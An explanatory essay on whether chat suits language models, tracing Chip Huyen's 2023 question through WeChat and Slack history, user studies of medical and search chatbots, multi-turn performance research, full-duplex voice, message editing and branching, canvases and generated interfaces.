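# Is Chat the Right Interface for Language Models? Chip Huyen's 2023 Challenge and the Alternatives Since

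## What Chip Huyen asked in 2023, and her case for chat

A chat interface is a screen or voice channel in which a person and a model exchange messages in ordinary language. Most people know large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mainly as a text box with the conversation so far above it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within months designers and programmers were arguing about whether chat suited everything people wanted to do with the models. Writing a letter, reading a chart and booking a trip are different tasks, and each already had its own kind of software.

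In August 2023 the engineer and author Chip Huyen published *Open challenges in LLM research*, a list of ten research directions she drew up after talking to people in industry and universities. The list began with hallucination (a model making things up) and also included cheaper models, new hardware and agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. Huyen raised the question of whether chat is the right interface under the ninth item, "Improve the efficiency of the chat interface". Since then, some developers have tried to improve the conversation itself, some have put the model inside documents and graphical programs, and some have let people hand a whole task to an agent.

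### How a chat interface works

The person sends a message. The application adds it to the end of the conversation so far, usually with the developer's instructions at the top, and sends it all to the model. The model produces the next message, the application displays it, and nothing more happens until the person writes again. A turn is what one party contributes before the other replies. The model's context is everything it receives when it produces a reply. In the basic design, the model has no other memory of the conversation, so its tenth reply can take account of the first message only if the application sends that message again.

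A good reply depends on the context the model is given. Huyen's example is a request for the best Vietnamese restaurant, which has different answers in Vietnam and the United States. She cites a finding that about 16.5 per cent of the questions in one widely used collection depend on such context. She suspects the share is higher in business, where a customer-support bot may need a customer's whole history. The application can fetch some of this context from files and databases, but the user has to realise that the rest matters and type it in.

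### Three reasons for chat and four gaps

Huyen wrote that she loves the chat interface, first because anyone can learn it quickly, even without any experience of computers or the internet. When she volunteered in a poor neighbourhood in Kenya in the early 2010s, nobody there had a computer, and she was astonished at how comfortably everyone did their banking by text message. Her second reason was that chat is accessible, since a person whose hands are busy can speak instead of typing. Her third was that chat is robust, because it accepts any request and returns some response, "even if the response isn't good".

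That last concession matters because a form that can't handle a request makes that obvious immediately, while a chatbot produces fluent text either way and the user has to notice when it is poor. The Kenyan example is good evidence that people without computers can learn to do business by text. But a bank offers a short list of transactions, and its customers mostly know which one they want, whereas a language model comes with no such list.

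Huyen also had specific complaints about chat. Chatbots were designed for one message per turn, but she often sends friends several in a row because she wants to insert a picture or link, has forgotten something, or doesn't want to put everything in one big paragraph. A chatbot that replies to the first message will answer before she has finished. (Full-duplex voice systems, which can listen and speak at the same time, later avoided the same assumption in a different way.) She also wanted better ways to give a model multimodal input, meaning images, sound, files or drawings as well as text. She thought most of the effort was going into models and very little into interfaces, and used NeVA, an Nvidia chatbot that takes images, as an example, with an apology to the team that built it.

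She asked how editing or deleting messages would change the flow of the conversation, but left the question open. Such changes are awkward because of the mechanism described above. If someone corrects the second message of a long exchange, every later reply was based on the old wording, and the designer has to decide whether to keep those replies, delete them or replace them with new ones.

The remaining gap Huyen listed was the use of models inside existing work, a point she credited to a talk by Linus Lee. Someone with a question about one column of a chart should be able to point to that column and ask. Several messages per turn, attached pictures and edited messages would all improve the chat window, but pointing at a chart moves the conversation out of that window to wherever the person is working. Her list, headed "improve the chat interface", therefore already included a reason to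 look beyond chat.

Huyen called the whole item "more of a UX problem" (UX is user experience, or how people understand and operate a product). She thought that technical knowledge alone would not solve it and that the field needed more people from non-technical backgrounds.

### The argument before ChatGPT

Huyen noted that the dispute is older than language models. In many countries, especially in Asia, chat had by then been the interface for about a decade of super-apps, single phone apps that combine messaging with payments, shopping and much else. She pointed readers to Dan Grover, who had moved from San Francisco to Guangzhou to work as a product manager on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. In *Chinese Mobile App UI Trends*, Grover (2014) described the "official accounts" through which banks, hospitals and government agencies answered messages inside WeChat, either automatically or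 through staff. Many institutions had an official account instead of an app or a mobile website. Grover also observed that voice messages worked well for older people who had little practice typing Chinese characters, which supports Huyen's point about speech.

Unlike a chat between friends, each official account had a menu at the bottom of the screen with shortcuts to its main features. By the spring of 2016, American technology companies were promoting chatbots as the successors to apps, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had ranked them with the web browser and the touch screen. Grover (2016) drew on WeChat's menus in *Conversational UIs* to argue that Silicon Valley had misread the app. Early official accounts had made customers type numbers, as on a telephone hotline. WeChat then added speech transcription and language processing, which made the conversation smarter, as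 well as fixed menus, web pages and payments, which let customers bypass it. According to Grover, the features that bypassed conversation were far more successful.

To make the point, Grover counted the taps needed to order a pizza. Microsoft's demonstration of a pizza-ordering bot took more than 73, while his own order through the menus of Pizza Hut's WeChat account took 16, including six for his PIN. This compares one order with one advertisement, and Grover worked on WeChat. Part of the comparison is also out of date, because the bot asked about each choice separately, while a current language model can take the size, topping and address in a single typed or spoken sentence. But Grover could also see the number of slices, the toppings, the delivery address and the exact price before he paid. Typing a sentence into a box does not show the customer these details, even with a better model.

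Croll (2016), in *On chat as interface*, was much more hopeful and thought messaging would probably replace apps, but worried about vocabulary. Buttons let the designer decide what a user can ask for, but in a chat the user can type anything. The designer therefore can't test every case, and the user has to guess which words will work, like the player of an old text adventure deciding whether to "take" the potion or "get" it. Croll saw some benefit for the company, because the transcript records every misunderstanding and each request is also a small piece of market research. Will Knight's article in *MIT Technology Review* that April, which Huyen also lists, drew on the Chinese experience too. Nieman Lab (2016) summarized it as showing that conversational interfaces "aren't always desirable".

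Users of Slack, a workplace messaging service, ran into the guessing problem. Slack's add-on programs, or bots, had worked only through conversation or typed commands. Users forgot the right words, and even which bots they had installed, according to Big Medium's *Slack and the Decline of Bots*. Slack responded by letting developers add buttons, windows and forms.

Language models have removed much of this difficulty, since "take the potion", "get the potion" and a misspelling of either will all work. Users still have to decide what is worth asking for and whether a conversation is the right way to get it.

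Huyen's reading list includes a study of which questions call for conversation, *What Types of Questions Require Conversation to Answer?* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with a million questions from AskReddit, an online forum for open-ended questions, and trained a classifier to pick out the ones that asked for help. They drew 500 of these at random and paid nine online workers to rate each question as if it were their own. One of the ratings was whether they would rather discuss the details with the answerer or simply ask and wait. The preference for discussion was strongest for questions about mental health, life advice, religion and social situations. It was among the weakest for food, household tips, technical questions about Reddit and requests to identify something from a description. This preference correlated strongly (0.72) with the belief that asker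 and answerer would have to work out the answer together.

Technology scored low as a category, but "Recommendation for a vacuum cleaner?" was among the highest-scoring questions, presumably because a sensible recommendation depends on the asker's floors, pets and budget. As with the Vietnamese restaurant, conversation is useful when the answer depends on facts that only the asker knows.

The ranking is rough. The workers judged strangers' questions without trying a chatbot, and in a check against hand-labelled examples, only 35 per cent of the questions the classifier selected were really requests for help. Huang and colleagues also distinguish between getting an answer in fluent language and exploring a question back and forth, a distinction that will probably stay useful longer than the scores. They suggest that people may often need only the answer, and that for such questions a system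 could take longer and reply by email.

### Starting a chat and getting a good result

Huyen's later writing complicates her claim that everyone can learn to use chat. In a January 2025 post on common mistakes in building AI products, she retold a story from Nhung Ho, vice president of AI at the software company Intuit. Intuit had built a chatbot to answer tax questions, but users did not find it useful. They hated typing, and when they saw a blank chat window, they did not know what the bot could do or what to write. Intuit added a few suggested questions to click on at each step, and the feedback became much more positive. Amelia Wattenberger, in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, had already complained that the only clue an empty text box gives users is that they should type. The Intuit story is second-hand and includes no figures, but the company's solution was the same as WeChat's and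 Slack's, which was to give people options to choose from.

Stronger evidence comes from a randomised trial in Britain, which Bean, Payne and colleagues reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint April 2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios written by three doctors, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants had to say what the person should do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Three groups could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

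When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group, which had no chatbot from the researchers, chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

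In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so much of their knowledge was lost because of what users typed and how the models interpreted it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the exchanges closely and found that in 16 the user began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more later. More was lost when participants chose their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The University of Oxford (2026) called this a "two-way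 communication breakdown", in which participants often did not know what information the models needed.

It is harder to say how much chat is to blame, because no group used the same models through a questionnaire or any other interface. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients exchanged chat messages with the same three models and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, which suggests that chat can convey the necessary information. But a language model can supply the details a doctor would want, which most people with a headache don't know to mention.

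The participants were also acting out a scenario, not actually ill, and the study ran from August to October 2024 with models that are now far out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether the people using them would do any better. A model that asks good questions, as a doctor does, might well draw out much of the information patients omit. It would help less when someone has already been given the right answer along with two wrong ones.

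*Improving Access to Online Health Information With Conversational Agents* (Bickmore et al., 2016) tested the questioning approach for searching the US National Cancer Institute's database of clinical trials. It compared a conversational tool with the institute's own search page in a randomised trial with 89 people, nearly all of them cancer patients. One task was to find a suitable clinical trial for an imaginary 70-year-old woman with breast cancer. Among participants with low health literacy, 5 of the 14 who used the conversational tool found a correct one, compared with none of the 8 who used the ordinary page.

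Those numbers are tiny, and their statistical significance is borderline. Across all participants, the success rates were 43 and 31 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were much more satisfied with the conversational tool, rating it 4.8 against 3.2 on a seven-point scale. But the tool also read text aloud, explained hard words and shortened the trials' titles, so its results can't be credited to conversation alone.

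Still, the design is a useful contrast to the chatbots in the British study. An animated character asked the user about age, type of cancer, location and preferences, and the user picked each reply from a list that changed at every turn. Users didn't have to type questions or know in advance which facts mattered, because the designers had worked that out for one database and one kind of search. Almost anyone can start using a general chatbot, as Huyen said, but the user has to volunteer the kind of facts that Bickmore's character asked for. Bickmore and colleagues removed that burden, but they gave up the openness Huyen valued, because their tool could only take requests that its designers had already put on a list.

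## Improving the conversation: turns, voice, editing and search

Most of Huyen's complaints were about chat as companies had built it. Two people planning a holiday by telephone can interrupt each other, change their minds and pause to look up a train time, all without needing a form with drop-down menus. That is the best argument for improving the conversation before replacing it. If chatbots are awkward because they expect one message per turn, misread pauses and handle corrections badly, developers can fix those faults, and people can keep an interface they already know how to use.

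### Taking turns by voice

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) compares the three designs that ChatGPT's voice mode has had. In the first, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third model read the reply aloud. Answers came slowly because each model had to wait for the one before it. The transcript also left out tone and pacing, so the language model received the same text for a hesitant "fine" as for a cheerful one.

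Advanced Voice Mode, the second design, used a single model that took in and produced sound. It was quicker and lost less information, but it still relied on a turn detector, which used silence to detect when the user had finished. Silence is poor evidence because, for the first half-second, someone who has finished a sentence sounds the same as someone trying to remember the name of a hotel. If the detector waits only briefly, it interrupts people who are still thinking, but waiting longer delays every reply. Background noise could also trigger a reply at the wrong moment.

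GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex and has no turn detector between the user and the model. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can still misjudge a pause, but if the user carries on, it can correct itself almost at once by falling silent. It can also say "mhmm" without taking over the conversation.

A model that has to react this fast has little time for hard questions. GPT-Live passes them to a second model, GPT-5.5 at launch, keeps talking while that model searches or reasons, and then works the result into the conversation. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that small talk covers only a short delay, so OpenAI's engineers tried to speed up every step of the hand-off. When a call begins, a server opens a session with the second model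 and loads the initial context, so that model is ready before the first hard question.

OpenAI removed turns from the audio, but ChatGPT still displays a voice conversation as written messages, and some of the company's safety and analytics software is also designed for them. A server therefore divides the overlapping speech into messages, using partial transcripts and timing to estimate who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, and its wording and even its speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once someone has held the floor for long enough. An "mm hmm" from the assistant usually shouldn't become a separate message, but a substantial interjection often should. Finalizing messages too early breaks the transcript into fragments, while waiting too long makes the text lag behind the speech. OpenAI keeps a provisional version for the screen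 and a final one for its records.

OpenAI asked people to compare the new and old systems in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 per cent of the time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports these figures and notes that OpenAI published no comparison with a rival's voice model. The answers also improved, so better turn-taking may not explain the whole preference. On a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, the score rose from 0.7 to 75.2 per cent, largely because GPT-5.5 now did the searching.

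OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) gives a more direct figure for interruptions. Speak, a language-learning company, found in early evaluations that the new model interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than earlier turn-based systems. This is one customer's result in a launch announcement. But learners pause to find words more than most people do, so a silence detector would serve them worst.

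At launch GPT-Live had no video or screen sharing, though the older voice modes kept both. Without screen sharing, users had to describe aloud whatever was in front of them or stop to upload a picture of it. Business and education workspaces could not use GPT-Live, and OpenAI warned of non-native accents and gaps in fluency in some languages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list file uploads in August, connected apps in September and more natural accents in October.

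### Sending more than one typed message

Huyen's own complaint was about typing, where products have changed less. Several now accept further messages while the model is working, at least on longer tasks. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT gained an "Update" button in late 2025 for adding information while it prepared a long answer. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers, describes two ways to treat such a message. Steering adds it to the current turn, although any tool already running will finish first. Queueing, the default, holds the message until the current turn ends and then gives it its own turn. Replit's *Message queue* describes a similar system for people who build software by chatting. They can edit, reorder or delete waiting messages, or push one into the current turn.

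Steering suits Huyen's example of a user who adds a forgotten detail. If the application queues the detail instead, the model finishes answering an incomplete request and then has to revise the answer. Queueing is better for a separate request, because steering could disrupt the model's work on the first one. Software can't always distinguish the two kinds of message, so Replit sensibly lets the user choose. But in all these products the model starts work on the first message at once, whereas a friend might wait a moment to see whether another was coming.

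GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, relaxes the other half of the rule. It can begin answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, and add findings later without another prompt. Users wait less, but someone who acts on the first part of an answer may miss something important added later.

### Changing something already said

Suppose a user asks a model to "Plan four days in Rome in May for two people, for under €1,500", and it produces an itinerary. The user adds that one of the travellers can't manage many stairs, and the model revises the plan. Then the travellers decide to go to Lisbon instead.

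The easiest correction is to type "Let's go to Lisbon instead". The context now contains the original request, two plans for Rome, the remark about stairs and the correction. That includes everything the model needs, such as the month and budget, but also a lot that no longer applies, such as advice about booking the Vatican museums. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of old material causing trouble. A user had received code that used a method called UMAP, and later asked the model to "use t-SNE instead". With the old reply in the context, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new program and introduced a bug. Without the old reply, it wrote correct code.

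The user could instead change "Rome" to "Lisbon" in the first message and regenerate the reply. The context then contains only the corrected request. But the edit also removes the later remark about stairs, which still matters because Lisbon has steep hills, so the user has to remember to repeat it.

Deleting the first message and keeping the later ones would be worse. The context would then open with an itinerary for Rome that nobody had apparently requested, followed by the remark about stairs and another itinerary for Rome. The budget and the month would survive only if the replies happened to repeat them. Asked for a restaurant near the hotel, the model would probably suggest one in Rome, because everything left in the context points there. (And if an agent had already booked that hotel, no change to the messages would cancel the booking.)

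When the travellers edit their first message, the application can keep the Rome conversation as a branch, an alternative continuation that starts from an earlier message. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) announced a simple version, in which users can edit a message and switch between the versions and their replies. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) applies the idea to exploratory programming and treats branches like those in version control, the system programmers use to keep parallel versions of their code. Branches would let our travellers compare the two cities without mixing up the plans. But anything they mentioned only in the Lisbon branch, such as a lower budget, would be missing from the Rome one.

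Changing earlier text also requires extra computation. A model breaks text into pieces called tokens and calculates a set of numbers for each one, which it uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them at every turn. Each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it. If the user adds "Let's go to Lisbon instead" at the end, the stored numbers remain valid and the model only has to process the new words. But if the application changes "Rome" in the first message, the model has to recalculate the numbers from that word onwards.

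Editing a message requires little recalculation if the application discards the later messages, but if it keeps a long conversation after the edit, the model has to process all of that conversation again. Two branches can share cached work up to the point where they split. OpenAI had the same problem with long voice calls, because shortening the earlier conversation to fit the model's limit invalidates the cache. According to Uberti and Malkani, the system prepares a second copy of the model with the shortened context while the first copy continues the call, then switches over.

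### When the request arrives in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details as they go, which is supposed to be one of the advantages of conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models handle this. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests, across six kinds of task including school mathematics, database queries and summaries of long documents, and split each one into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages give the facts one at a time.

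A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each version of each instruction ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models performed 39 per cent worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message as a list, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

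Laban and colleagues ran everything ten times, which let them separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. They tended to guess the missing facts, propose a complete solution too early and then build on it after the real facts arrived. There was no such drop in translation, which a model can do a few sentences at a time.

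Laban and colleagues advise users to ask a struggling model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and take the result to a new conversation. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. The score rose only to 76.6 when the simulated user repeated all the pieces at the end of the old conversation, but it reached 90.9 when the same pieces were sent in one message in a new conversation. The facts were the same in both cases, so the earlier exchange itself lowered the score. That is a reason to edit the first message of the Rome conversation (and mention the stairs again) rather than add a correction.

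The simulated users revealed one fact per turn, which real users don't do, and the tasks all had answers that a computer could score. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, because people misunderstand things and give up. Real conversations could also go better, since a user who notices a wrong assumption can object immediately.

Newer models do better, but the problem remains. In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the six tasks with five models for *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. The gap between whole and split instructions was 19.3 points out of 100 for GPT-4o, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also replaced the models' earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had them write the final answer again. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329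 successes into failures. Removing the old replies helped most when the model had to issue commands to other software, and hurt when it was writing code. A chat application therefore can't solve the problem simply by hiding all of the model's earlier replies from it.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested a situation closer to the travellers'. Its simulated users also revised details, for example from New York to Brooklyn, or moved on to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. On school mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 per cent with a complete question and 97.0 after two revisions. It scored 87.5 after two changes of task and 80.5 after a mixture of six changes. With a recent model, adding "Let's go to Lisbon instead" is probably fairly safe. The risk grows when the travellers move from flights to restaurants to hotels and change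 their minds along the way.

On database questions, Tack and colleagues tried restating the user's current request in full at every turn. After the task changed, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single complete question. The experimenters knew exactly what the simulated user wanted. A real application would not, but it could keep a short summary of the request on screen and let the user correct it.

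Developers may be able to fix some of the trouble without changing the interface. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to respond to a request spread over several messages as they would if it came in one, using the models' own behaviour as the example. The models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that bigger models alone won't close it. It proposes using a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. Both results suggest that spreading a request over several turns need not lose information, and that developers have so far trained and tested models too much on complete requests.

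### Looking things up

A plan for Lisbon also needs current prices and opening hours, which a model can't reliably supply from its training. When a chat system searches, the model writes one or more queries, and the application runs them and adds the resulting passages to the context. The model then writes a reply based on those passages, with links to the pages. A user who has been discussing Lisbon hotels can just ask "and in October?", because the model can fill in the rest of the query from the conversation. The links show where a claim is supposed to come from, but the user still has to open the page to check that it supports the claim.

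*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which participants researched and compared products. They were randomly assigned to use either a search tool based on a language model or a traditional search engine. Those with the language model finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries and found the experience more satisfying. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was correct, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong. In the second experiment, highlighting doubtful passages in colour helped people notice the errors.

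The work began in 2023, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind. This may not make users more careful, because people who rarely catch an error have less reason to check. Spatharioti and colleagues conclude that search tools need to communicate uncertainty well, and a fluent paragraph does not do that by itself.

What a chat system shows beside an answer also affects how quickly and accurately people can check it. The user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers against a full document, a few passages retrieved from it, or an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. The explanations were also quick to use, but people trusted them too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. A chat system would therefore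 probably do better to show the relevant sentence from its source than to add a paragraph defending its answer.

Search can supply facts the user doesn't have, but the user still has to ask for them. Since October 2026, OpenAI's coding app, Codex, has also helped some subscribers with the wording by suggesting their next message, which they can accept with the Tab key and edit before sending. Codex bases its suggestions on the conversation so far, so they can't help someone facing an empty chat window. A traveller who likes the suggested walk through Lisbon, apart from one steep stretch in the middle, still has to describe that stretch by voice or keyboard, even though pointing to it on the map would be easier.

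## Putting the model inside the work: pointing, canvases and generated interfaces

The traveller who wants to avoid one steep stretch in Lisbon could drag the route onto the next street, if the map allowed it. Designers call this direct manipulation, which means selecting, dragging or editing a visible object instead of describing the action in words. Critics of chat think a great deal of work is similar, because people can already see what they want to change and typing a description of it is an unnecessary step.

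### The case against prose

Less than two months after ChatGPT appeared, Henley (2023) objected in *Natural language is the lazy user interface* that chat leaves the user to do all the work of asking good questions and making sense of the replies.

Wattenberger argued that designers could take over much of this work. Everything in a prompt is context, and a designer who knows what a tool is for can collect a lot of it with ordinary controls. Her team's prototype for searching technical documentation had a few sliders, so beginners and experts could get different answers without describing themselves in every question.

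She accepted that language is good for rough direction and can bring a user to the right neighbourhood, but she found it much worse at reaching the right house. To show this, she gave ChatGPT a paragraph from Thoreau's *Walden* and asked it to improve the text, then to make the language more active. Each time she got a whole new paragraph, and had to scroll back and forth to find out what had changed. (Thoreau's "good place for business" had become "an exceptional business destination".)

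In *the case against conversational interfaces* (julian.digital, 2025), Julian Lehr argues that speed and convenience always win. His ideal of effortless communication comes from his grandparents' breakfast table, where his grandmother never had to ask for the butter because his grandfather sensed that she was about to. Taken literally, this is an argument against making any request, even by pointing.

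*Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (2026) is more practical. It argues that prose is ambiguous and tedious on a phone, and that people would rather press buttons and read tables. These are faults of prose, not the models, which can take input from a form and also produce one for the user to fill in. It therefore recommends moving people from prose to structured controls as quickly as possible.

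That goes too far for some requests. A traveller can point to the steep street, but not to "somewhere quieter", which isn't on the screen until the model suggests it. The critics have a stronger case when the user wants to change or ask about part of something already visible.

### Asking about one column of a chart

Huyen's chart example is of this kind. She credited a talk by Linus Lee, who, according to MLOps Community's *Generative Interfaces Beyond Chat*, was building prototypes of new AI interfaces at the software company Notion.

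Suppose a sales manager has a chart with one column per month, and March is surprisingly low. To ask a chatbot about it, she has to attach a screenshot or paste in the figures, then say which column she means, and which chart if there are two. If she sends a screenshot, the model has to estimate March's sales from the height of the column, and it has no access to anything the picture leaves out, such as a filter that excludes online sales.

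If she can click on the column and type "Why is this so low?", the click shows the application what "this" refers to. The application can then add the month, the exact figure, the filter and the relevant rows of the spreadsheet to the model's context, so she doesn't have to type them out.

The designer still has to decide what a click should send. March is low only compared with other months, so the model probably needs the neighbouring months and the previous March as well. In a chart that divides each column by product, a click might refer to the month or to one product. The user still has to say what they want, because the same click could come before "Why is this so low?" or "Make this one red".

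ChatGPT now comes close to Huyen's example in a few places. According to OpenAI, users of its Health tab have been able to select a chart, metric or record since 28 September 2026 and get an explanation based on their own health data. They select the whole chart, though, rather than one column. An add-in for Microsoft Word, released the same month, can revise a passage the user selects. Plugins can also show a side panel where the user selects information for ChatGPT to use. All of this works only if a developer has connected the program to ChatGPT, and users who want to ask about a chart in any other program still have to take a screenshot.

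Multimodal input has moved closer to what Huyen wanted. On a phone, ChatGPT users can now draw a sketch and describe the picture they want based on it, or open a generated image and add comments about what to change. Both features arrived on 8 September, and audio uploads followed in October. Users often still have to explain which part of an attachment matters, but sketches and comments on an image reduce some of that explaining.

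### Canvases

A canvas is a document, program or design shown beside the chat that both the person and the model can edit. The best-known early versions, Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's Canvas, date from 2024. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) describes both as side-by-side workspaces where people build documents, code and user interfaces through dialogue.

A canvas provides the "working buffer" whose absence Wattenberger had called a "complete non-starter" for editing prose or code. It holds a single current version of the text, and the user can correct a word by hand or select a sentence and ask the model to rewrite it. If the application changes only that sentence and marks the change, the user can check one sentence instead of comparing the old and new paragraphs. At the next turn, the application has to send the model the current text, including the user's corrections,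 or the model may undo them.

This also helps with the long, wandering conversations in which models lose track of a request. If the Lisbon itinerary is on a canvas, the travellers can lower the budget there, and the latest figure is always on the page. But the old budget may still be in the chat. Unless the application specifies which one the model should follow, the canvas can add to the conflicting information already in the context.

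OpenAI introduced Pages, its newer product for this kind of work, on 29 September 2026 for eligible paying customers. A user can turn a conversation into a Page or start writing on an empty one, then edit the text directly or ask ChatGPT to revise it or add charts. Several people can work on the same Page, each with their own ChatGPT, without seeing one another's private chats. Slides, which followed in October, applies the same idea to presentations.

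The canvases that GitHub (2026) introduced in June can show more than documents, such as a plan, a web browser or the state of a software release. The agent updates the canvas as it works, and the developer can edit, reorder or approve things in the same place. GitHub argued that chat is good for giving instructions and resolving ambiguity, but that once an agent starts working, the conversation becomes "a long scroll of decisions, logs, and corrections".

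The GitHub documentation illustrates this with a kanban board, on which cards represent tasks and columns represent stages such as "to do" and "done". A person drags a card to another column, while the agent moves cards by calling "move_card" and reads the board by calling "get_board". The person and the agent change the same stored data, so neither has to tell the other what has moved. Developers create such a board by describing it in chat, including what people and the agent should each be able to do with it.

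### Interfaces made for one question

A developer has to ask for that board before using it, but a model can also include a generated interface in its answer, such as buttons, charts, forms or a small tool made for that request. Four friends who ask how to divide a restaurant bill might get a calculator with a line for each person. If one of them had a second dessert, they can change a number instead of sending a correction and waiting for another reply.

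One way to build this is to give the model a fixed catalogue of components, such as maps, tables and date pickers. The model chooses a component and fills in the data, and the application displays it. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) call this "Templated UI" and cite the 2023 version of Google's chatbot Bard as an example. Developers can test every component in advance, and users see the same controls each time. But the model can't offer a control that nobody has built, which was also the limitation of the menus in Bickmore's clinical-trials tool.

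Leviathan and colleagues at Google prefer to let the model write the code for an entire web page, which runs in the user's browser. When someone asked their system to explain fractals in depth, it made a page with sliders for building a Koch snowflake one step at a time, a feature that a general catalogue would be unlikely to include.

The disadvantages are delay and errors. A page often takes a minute or two to generate, although users can start on a partly finished page in about half that time. Errors have become much rarer with better models. On one set of prompts, 29 per cent of results had errors with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none did with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.

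*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. The system first turns the user's question into a list of requirements and a map of the screens the user might visit. It then describes each component as a finite-state machine, which lists the states the component can be in, the events that can occur and the state that follows each event. A play button, for instance, is either stopped or playing, and a click switches it from one to the other. The model writes the page from this plan, using ready-made clocks, maps and charts where they fit. A model then scores several versions against criteria written for that question, and the system revises the best one until it scores 90 out of 100 or has gone through five rounds.

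All that checking can take several minutes, and the system builds an interface even for questions that need only a sentence. OpenAI's Intelligent UI, which reached ChatGPT with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026, avoids unnecessary interfaces by choosing a format to suit the question. It can reply with a comparison, a diagram, a calculator, a bill splitter or a game, or with plain text when that works best. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model selects these interfaces from a catalogue or writes them from scratch. Free users got the feature a day after most paying ones, so generated interfaces are now part of ordinary chat.

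### What people prefer and how well they do

Leviathan and colleagues compared generated interfaces with other ways of answering prompts from LMArena, a public site for comparing models. They took 100 prompts, dropped eight, and showed each pair of results to two raters. The raters preferred the generated page to a normal formatted chat answer 82.8 per cent of the time, and the chat answer 13.9 per cent of the time. They preferred pages that freelance web developers had made for the same prompts to the generated ones, by 50 per cent to 35.3 per cent. The raters saw finished pages, so the results don't account for the time spent waiting for a page to generate, which a person with a quick question would notice.

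Chen and colleagues recruited 428 people to compare answers to 100 questions, with three people judging each pair. Their generated interfaces beat text answers from Claude 3.7 by 84 per cent to 12, and those from GPT-4o by 69 to 30. The first result probably overstates the interfaces' advantage. Claude had included an artifact in 26 per cent of its answers, and the researchers removed these, which may have left some answers without their main content.

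The test questions also came from a model. When 76 people supplied 380 questions of the kind they normally asked, the generated interface won only 50.8 per cent of the comparisons and the chat answer won 41.1 per cent. This result is more useful for a general chatbot, and it supports a system that can choose between the two. In the main study, the preference for generated interfaces was strongest for data analysis (93.8 per cent) and weakest for advanced machine learning (50 per cent), where a written explanation often worked just as well.

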